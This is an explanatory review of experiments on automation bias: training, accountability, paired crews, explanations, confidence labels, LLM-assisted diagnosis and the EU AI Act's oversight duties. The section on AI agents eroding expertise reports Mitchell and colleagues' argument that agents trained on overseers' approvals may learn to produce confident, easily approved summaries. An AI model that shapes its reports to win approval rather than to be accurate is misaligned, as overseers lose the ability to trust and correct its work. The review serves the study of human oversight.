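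Nobody knows how long this effect lasts beyond a few hours. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building occasional errors into the working system and telling people when they miss one, which would repeat the lesson. The employer would then need a way to stop anyone who missed a planted error from acting on it and causing harm.

### Answering for the decision

Accountability gives an operator more reason to avoid mistakes that mainly harm other people. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors.

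Kupfer and colleagues did not find this benefit in their experiment. They told a third group that European data protection law made them responsible for the selection and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterward. These participants reported feeling more responsible, but they neither checked more nor chose better applicants than the group with basic instructions. People in experiments may expect to be evaluated anyway, so the extra instruction may have added little.

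The effect of accountability may also depend on what people are accountable for. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for how they made a decision improved performance, while holding them accountable for the outcome did not. An operator can control how carefully she checks, but not whether a sensible check misses an error. However, an employer who rewards checking has to measure it, and Manzey's simulation showed that people can open every reading without taking it in.

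### A second crew member

In the same experiment as the three kinds of training, Skitka tested whether a second person would catch some of the errors that the first one missed, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" also tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the "copilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work on, in place of a real copilot's other duties.

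The pairs did not do reliably better on either kind of error. On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected a benefit that large.

Doing multiplication may have kept the copilots from watching, and both students had the same aid, whose silence could reassure them. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. A related NASA experiment also found automation bias in two-person pilot crews, but it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

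A colleague is probably more useful if she has not seen the aid's answer or if she has different evidence, for example from opening a bag that the screener has seen only on X-ray.

### Showing the reasoning

Explanations are meant to let operators check advice by looking for a faulty step instead of working out the whole answer. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same vehicle-selection experiment that tested their confidence labels. Each student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which hazards it had counted. If the aid had overlooked a hazard, that hazard's symbol was missing from the graph.

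| | Basic display | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The advice was right on 75 of every 100 missions, so these rates imply about 82 or 83 correct decisions per 100 with the basic display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all of the gain came from missions where the advice was right. The students did not get better at catching the aid's errors, even though the fuller display contained evidence of them.

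The students had been right on 83% of practice missions without the aid, so the basic display seems not to have improved their overall accuracy. With either display, they may have done worse on the missions where the aid was wrong than they would have done alone. This comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and the aid's errors may have fallen on harder missions.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a similar task with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Fuller explanations cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and helped people accept correct advice from the less reliable aid. But people using the more reliable aid rejected 65% of the wrong advice with fuller explanations and 67% with simpler ones.

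Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the explanations less closely when the aid was usually right. They did not record where people looked, so they could not tell whether participants ignored the explanations or read them without spotting the error. A missing symbol may also be hard to notice because nothing draws attention to it, as with an event that the aid does not announce.

Studies in medicine also give reasons for caution about explanations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomized study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not fully undo the harm. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations can also take effort to read, and in Vogl's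 experiment with Army aviators, explanatory displays raised workload.

### Showing the confidence

An aid that displays its confidence could help operators focus their checking on the advice most likely to be wrong. The labels in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues were accurate enough for this. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time, and the students knew these figures. Yet students with the labels did no better overall than those without them.

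A signal detection analysis suggests that participants adjusted too little to the aid's confidence. Their average criterion for accepting advice was −0.23 when the aid was somewhat confident and −0.53 when it was highly confident, where a lower number means greater readiness to accept. Given how well they could tell right advice from wrong, the best values would have been about −0.2 and −1.2. Their criterion was therefore nearly ideal for somewhat confident advice, but they were too reluctant to accept highly confident advice.

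To get the most missions right, the students should have accepted about 98% of the correct high-confidence advice and 63% of the wrong high-confidence advice. They actually accepted 91% and 36%. Using the confidence labels better would therefore have improved their overall performance but also led them to accept more of the aid's wrong advice.

Confidence displays have worked better in some other settings. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

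### Physicians and a language model's errors

Twenty hours of training did not prevent over-reliance in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians from Pakistan had learned what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and could also choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians could see error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

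The physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, found that AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The cases may have differed, but the physicians who had access to flawed advice may well have scored higher overall than they would have with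 no advice.

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores. A textbook with the same errors might have lowered them just as much, and the result would then reflect the effect of bad advice in general rather than a bias toward automation. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same flawed recommendations, attributed to ChatGPT in one group and to an experienced colleague in the other, and giving a third group no advice. A larger drop in scores in the ChatGPT group would point to a special deference to AI, while equal drops would support the objection.

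In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. That supports Zwaan and colleagues, although identifying aircraft is very different from diagnosing a patient. A hospital has to prevent the errors either way, but if physicians accept confident advice too readily from anyone, a course about AI covers only part of the problem.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a nudge, a cue meant to influence a choice without restricting it. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, both based on the average from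 three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That result covers all six cases, so the physicians may have caught more errors, made better use of the correct advice, or both. It is also unclear which part of the nudge helped. The traffic light could add information that an aid's own confidence cannot, because other models may detect a mistake that ChatGPT misses. But the researchers had inserted these mistakes themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect other models to make them too. If several models make the same natural error, the light could turn green beside wrong advice and make a physician more likely to accept it.

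### Whether expertise protects

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reported weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing their own work, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. But only three of the nine studies that found the bias tested experts on their own work. Two others tested people with medical knowledge on unfamiliar work, such as labeling the topics of medical articles.

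Experts can still make many such errors on familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
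|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These figures include no baseline for the same images without suggestions, so some of the gap could come from harder images. A study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents, but it tested only 20.

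### When the aid erodes the expertise

Experts can protect against an aid's errors only while they keep their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, erode the skills their overseers need. Someone who approves an agent's work does less of that work herself, so she gets less practice. The agent also produces plans and results faster than she can review them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue, so she may stop reading the requests closely. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

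One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They cite earlier research on automation, developers' accounts of losing track of their code, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They ran no experiment, and this evidence does not show how many more of an agent's errors people miss after months of overseeing it. A study could measure that by testing people on similar errors before and after those months, alongside a group that kept doing the work by hand.

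Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the AI, rotation between tasks and errors planted in the agent's output. An overseer who misses planted errors could take a break or retrain. Ten planted errors would give a fairly clear warning. Someone who normally catches 80% of errors would miss five or more of the ten only about 3% of the time, while someone whose catch rate had fallen to 40% would miss that many about 83% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

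Practice can't help when nobody has time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can work at superhuman speed and take irreversible actions. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) warns that professionals who consult an AI may ask colleagues for advice less often and so lose another way of keeping up their expertise.

### Awareness as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must enable the people who oversee such a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and intervene in the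 system's operation. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, so the original date may no longer apply.

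Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places the duty to raise awareness on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the staffing and the targets, all of which can also lead people to over-rely on the system. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

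The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. Skitka's training prevented only some commission errors, and many of Manzey's students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Awareness is still worth having because it takes little effort to teach, but it can't give an overloaded operator more time to check or the knowledge she would need to recognize a mistake.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because the correct decision is often unknown. Planted errors would avoid this problem, since the correct answer is known in advance. A regulator could ask a deployer what share of planted errors its staff catch during a normal shift, which a signed statement that they had read about automation bias would not show. It could then compare that share with how well the staff judge the same cases without the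 system.
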